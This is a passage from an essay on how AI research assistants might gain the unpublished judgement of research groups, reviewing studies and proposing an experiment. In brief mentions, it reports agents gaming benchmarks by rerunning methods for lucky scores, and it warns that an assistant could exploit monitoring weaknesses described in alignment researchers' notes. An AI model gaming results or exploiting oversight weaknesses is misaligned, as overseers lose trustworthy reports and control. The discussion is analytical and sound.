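An assistant that judges ideas independently is useful even when specialists are usually right. Suppose researchers reject 100 ideas, ten of which would have worked. An assistant with exactly the same taste would reject all 100. One that disagreed at random about ten of them would recover, on average, one good idea and nine bad ones. Those ten are worth testing if each test takes half an hour, but not if each takes four months. An assistant whose disagreements were better than random would find more good ideas in the same number of tests.

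A language model, however, has only part of this independence. It may not know the opinions researchers keep to themselves, but it has learned from their papers and probably shares many of the mistakes in them. The near-uniform methods for sycophancy suggest that published work can strongly shape what a model proposes. A model may therefore be more useful for challenging a private consensus than a published one.

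Experiments can't correct every wrong starting belief in alignment, because they often measure a substitute for what researchers care about. For example, a test of honesty in a simulated conversation may provide little evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists usually correct bad judgements through repeated testing, which works well in physics and less well in psychology. In alignment, an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

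### The most and least exposed tasks

Missing opinions matter least for tasks with a quick and trustworthy test, such as writing code for a specified experiment, tuning a training method or searching for ways to fix a fault that good benchmarks already measure. An assistant may begin with an outdated idea of what works, but a few results will correct it. Someone still has to check for cheating, which Chen and colleagues confirmed in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most often, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

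Even these tasks depend on earlier choices that are harder to test. People chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and the agents could improve only what the benchmarks measured. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from proposing and trying out ideas to designing good evaluations. An assistant helping to design evaluations might copy a popular benchmark that specialists privately consider misleading, and every later result that relied on it would have the same flaw.

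When an assistant suggests follow-up experiments, its gaps in knowledge of the field's views pose a moderate risk. Kanke's models produced many worthwhile ideas, and a researcher with enough computing power could run them all. The risk grows when experiments are so slow or expensive that the researcher can run only a few, because the assistant's ranking then affects which ones are chosen.

When a model reviews research proposals, how much it matters that the model doesn't know the field's actual views depends on the purpose of the review. If a researcher wants to know what a selection panel will think, a model that doesn't know the panel's opinions can only guess. Those opinions matter less if the researcher wants to know whether a project will work, because they are useful evidence but can be wrong.

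Choosing an organisation's research directions and judging whether a system is safe are the most exposed tasks. Both require someone to weigh many related pieces of evidence, and a wrong conclusion may take years to disprove. Companies don't seem to have delegated the choice of research directions yet. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

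## Ways to supply what the record lacks

Before relying on an assistant to help choose research directions, researchers could give it some of what the public record leaves out. What they should collect depends on why the information is missing. Failed experiments are often recorded in notebooks, but researchers can't write down habits they haven't noticed.

### Keeping the failures

Failed experiments are the easiest omission to repair, because many laboratories already write them down. For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues searched their laboratory's old notebooks for records of thousands of attempts to grow crystals, including unpublished failures. They trained a model on these records to predict which attempts would succeed, then tried organic ingredients the laboratory hadn't used before. The model's recommended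 conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose by intuition.

This comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the notebooks contained successes too. Toniato and colleagues (2025) looked at failures more directly in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* and found that failed reactions improved a model's predictions when successes were scarce. In one data set, the model did well with as few as 20 successes and at least 40 times as many failures.

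A group that saved every run would give its assistant successes and failures in their true proportions, so the selection formula would be unnecessary. The archive would still include only experiments people had chosen to try. Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over chemists because their software usually logs every run. But a log rarely records what the researcher hoped to find, or whether they later blamed a failure on a bug. An assistant that mistook a bug for evidence against a method could steer newcomers away from a good idea.

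### Searching a group's own notes

Research groups record some of their working habits in meeting notes, chat messages and code comments that outsiders never see. *AquiLLM* (Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that lets a research group ask questions about its own material. The software searches the group's documents for the passages most relevant to a question and puts them into a language model's prompt. It can also transcribe recordings, and all of it can run on computers the group controls.

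Groups can attach instructions to a collection of documents, such as a plotting standard or a checklist for processing data. The software adds them to the prompt whenever somebody starts a chat about that collection. Somebody still has to write the checklist, so this helps with knowledge people could put into words but haven't. The first laser builders would not have learned about the short lead this way.

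In an earlier test, five astronomers from one research group rated 141 of the system's answers, which drew on 31 astronomy documents. Answers about facts and scientific interpretation got the highest ratings, and comparisons got the lowest, particularly when the evidence was spread over several documents. That weakness could matter a good deal for unwritten opinions, since a group may express its doubts about a method in separate remarks months apart.

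Stark and colleagues tested the system on formal documents. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on meeting minutes, Slack messages or code comments, so nobody knows how well it captures tacit knowledge. The test questions also didn't cover which projects were worth pursuing.

### Learning from what experts do

People who can't explain a skill may still leave records of using it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to extract maths tutors' reasoning from their replies to children's mistakes. They gave 320 short exchanges to GPT-4o, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They compared the eight-step guide it produced with a three-step guide that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

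Then 456 people who had never tutored maths wrote replies to new mistakes, some with one of several guides and some with none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Novices without a guide averaged 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview guide averaged 0.43 below, and those with the guide based on the exchanges averaged 0.09 above.

Most of that advantage came from the scores for caring, where the two guides differed by 0.82 points. They didn't differ significantly on usefulness. The second step of GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". The interviewed tutors had also mentioned encouragement, but the interview guide listed it as one of about ten possible strategies. So the experts could put this part of their skill into words, and GPT-4o mainly made it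 more prominent.

In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General tutoring tips from two university websites worked about as well overall as the guide based on the exchanges, but scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. This gap suggests that GPT-4o learned something specific to maths. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its usefulness ratings correlated with those of experienced tutors at only 0.54.

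None of this involved research judgement, which would be harder to learn the same way. A tutor responds to hundreds of mistakes, while a research leader might choose a few projects a year and wait months to learn whether they were good. The closest evidence is from TASTE, where examples of researchers' earlier verdicts helped one model and hurt another.

### Sending a model to ask

A model could also ask people what they know. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to document a company's data tables by questioning employees. After each answer, the agent rewrites its description of the table, criticises the result and decides what to ask next. If an employee names a colleague who might know more, the agent goes to that colleague, much as Collins found the laser laboratories.

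The agent's final description mentioned every column of the table in 94.9% of 864 simulations, which were set in invented companies of 20 to 200 people. The agent reached, in only about 30% of runs, the one employee who knew everything, so it usually had to piece the description together from people who knew parts of it.

The 94.9% is less impressive than it sounds. According to Zuin and colleagues, the agent knows the names of the table and its columns before it starts, so mentioning them all is weak evidence that it learned much from anyone. Language models also played the employees, each with a written list of the facts it knew. Real employees may not realise what matters and may have reasons to keep quiet. The researchers have since started trying the agent with real staff at their own company. They report better documentation but give no figures.

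An agent like this might recover details that researchers would happily explain if asked. It could do this more cheaply than a sociologist who visits twelve laboratories, but it might miss hesitations that a good interviewer would follow up on.

### Collecting opinions and the reasons for them

Surveys work well for opinions that people could easily state. A field could repeat a short metasurvey every year with the same wording to detect changes of mind before anybody writes a paper about them. Interviews take longer but also collect reasons. Talking to a colleague before giving a final answer might help respondents, since discussion in TASTE seemed to make researchers' confident judgements more consistent.

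Reviewers already write down the reasons for their judgments, but most journals keep them private. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, intends to publish a condensed review with each paper it accepts. One of the reviewers writes this for potential readers and describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. In October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions, and the first papers are now under review.

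The founders tried the idea at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the wording, but there was very little conflict. They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for the journal. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

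These reviews will still be a selective record. Rejected papers don't get one, and if authors withdraw a paper because they can't accept the review's wording, the journal publishes nothing. A model trained on the reviews would learn what reservations reviewers had about papers they accepted, but not why they rejected others. The Unjournal, which also pays reviewers, publishes their full reports with numerical ratings and the authors' responses. It studies how well the ratings predict other measures of quality, which would help anyone deciding how much weight a model should give the ratings.

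### Giving a survey to a model

A user can give a model survey results without retraining it by pasting in the exact question, the date, who was eligible, how many replied and what share chose each answer. If someone asks how many NLP researchers expect scaling to solve nearly every important problem, a model relying on its training text alone might repeat researchers' own overestimate. With the 2022 survey in its prompt, it could report the actual share and warn that the figure is old.

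The totals don't show which opinions go together. If a share p of respondents hold one view and a share q hold another, the share who hold both lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

In that survey, 82% wanted more ideas from neighbouring fields and 50% thought most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track. If the same people answered both questions, the share who held both opinions was between 32% and 50%. A model that estimates that share will probably make people look too consistent, as the simulated physicists were. Researchers can avoid this by publishing anonymised individual answers, although in a small field a few details may identify someone.

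A survey also leaves out the questions nobody thought to ask, and usually the reasons behind the answers. A model may give a survey too much weight. ChatGPT largely followed papers from viXra when Collins and colleagues told it to trust them, and it might do the same with a survey that only 5% of a field answered. Including the response rate in the prompt might make the model more cautious, but isn't guaranteed to.

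### Letting a model join the conversation

Surveys and archives are unlikely to supply the judgement people acquire by living among a group. Collins and Thorne think developers may soon be able to place a model in a community such as gravitational-wave physics, where it could learn from conversation as Collins did. They would also like to study how people become members of a group by running experiments on such models that would be unethical on humans.

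Collins and Thorne nevertheless call regular training on speech "a dangerous development". Expert groups decide who takes part in their discussions, and so control which new ideas are considered. If developers fed models a constant stream of speech from everywhere, nobody would make that selection, and Collins and Thorne think there would be far too much material to correct afterwards. They compare the danger to social media, which has let conspiracy theories into scientific arguments. They are also uneasy about corrections by developers, which they liken to the work of Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

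This worry applies mainly to general chatbots. A research group that gives an assistant access to its own meetings has already decided who attends them. But someone in the group must choose which meetings and messages to include, and an assistant with access only to the meetings the director chairs may learn mostly the director's opinions.

Transcripts may also be a poor substitute for taking part. A newcomer who misjudges a joke about a noisy detector sees the others' faces and learns from the mistake. A model that only receives the transcript has no chance to learn this way. Collins and Thorne hope to study what happens when models learn from speech, but they report no test of it.

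### What recording costs

People who know their conversations are being recorded may stop saying the things that made them worth recording. Members of the US interest-rate committee seem to have done this once they knew the public would read their transcripts. A private archive might inhibit people less, but researchers can't be sure it will stay private. A junior researcher may also worry more about a supervisor reading the archive than about the public reading it.

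One compromise is to keep the discussion private and publish a summary. The Alignment Journal plans to do this because its founders believe public review makes authors and reviewers less honest and more combative. The summary loses detail, but the participants can check it before anyone else reads it.

Private text can also be confidential or dangerous. A group that keeps sensitive notes in a searchable collection can limit who searches it and delete the notes later. If developers train a model on the notes instead, its users may be able to extract parts of them, and removing the information afterwards is difficult. Alignment researchers' notes may describe weaknesses in the methods they use to monitor AI systems, which an assistant with access to the notes could exploit.

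Finally, a group's private opinions can be wrong, as Berlin's chemists were about cellulose, and a model trained on the group's conversations would learn its mistakes. Material from several groups that disagree would reduce this risk, especially if the assistant reports who holds which view. But rival groups are unlikely to share their notes, and the groups that do share may already think alike.

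### An experiment to measure the benefit

Nobody seems to have measured whether private material improves an assistant's research judgement. To test this, several research groups could save their meetings, chat and internal reviews for six months, then stop adding to the archive. One copy of the same assistant would search only public papers, a second would also search its group's archive, and a third would search public papers and an equally large archive from an unrelated field. The third copy would help check whether any improvement came simply from having more text. Cho and colleagues used a similar control when they tested guides from writing instruction on maths mistakes.

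The researchers would then judge pairs of new proposals, alone and off the record, and estimate the probability that each project would reach a stated result. Each copy of the assistant would answer the same questions. The experimenters would have to exclude any proposal that the group had already discussed in the archive, because the assistant could look up the verdict.

The experiment needs two scores. One is how often the assistant prefers the same proposal as the researchers. The other compares its probabilities with what happens later, using the squared error

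(p − r)²

where p is the probability it gave and r is 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the assistant gives a project an 80% chance from public papers alone and 30% once it can search the archive. If the project fails, the archive reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.09. If the project succeeds, the archive raises the error from 0.04 to 0.49.

If an archive improved only the agreement score, the assistant would have learned the group's opinions without getting better at predicting results. The assistant could still help a newcomer learn what colleagues think, but it would be a poor basis for choosing projects.

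The test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need roughly

n = 7.8 × d / g²

pairs of proposals, where g is the improvement in the share of pairs on which the assistant agrees with the researchers, and d is the share on which the two copies choose differently. If the copies differ on 25% of pairs and the archive improves agreement by 7 percentage points, n is about 400, more than four times the number in TASTE. If two researchers each read both proposals in every pair, at ten minutes a proposal, the reading alone would take about 270 hours.

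Later results are harder to collect because researchers seldom carry out projects they expect to fail. Scoring only the projects that went ahead would not show whether the group had been right about the rest, so the experimenters would have to pay someone to carry out a random sample of the rejected proposals. Short experiments with measurable results would cost less, but private opinions matter least for those.

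Groups with old chat logs could get an answer sooner. They could give the assistant everything up to some past date and ask about projects that started afterwards and have since finished. The model's training cutoff would have to fall before the projects' results appeared, which would rule out many of the newest models. The groups would also need records of the projects they rejected, most of which would still have no result to score.
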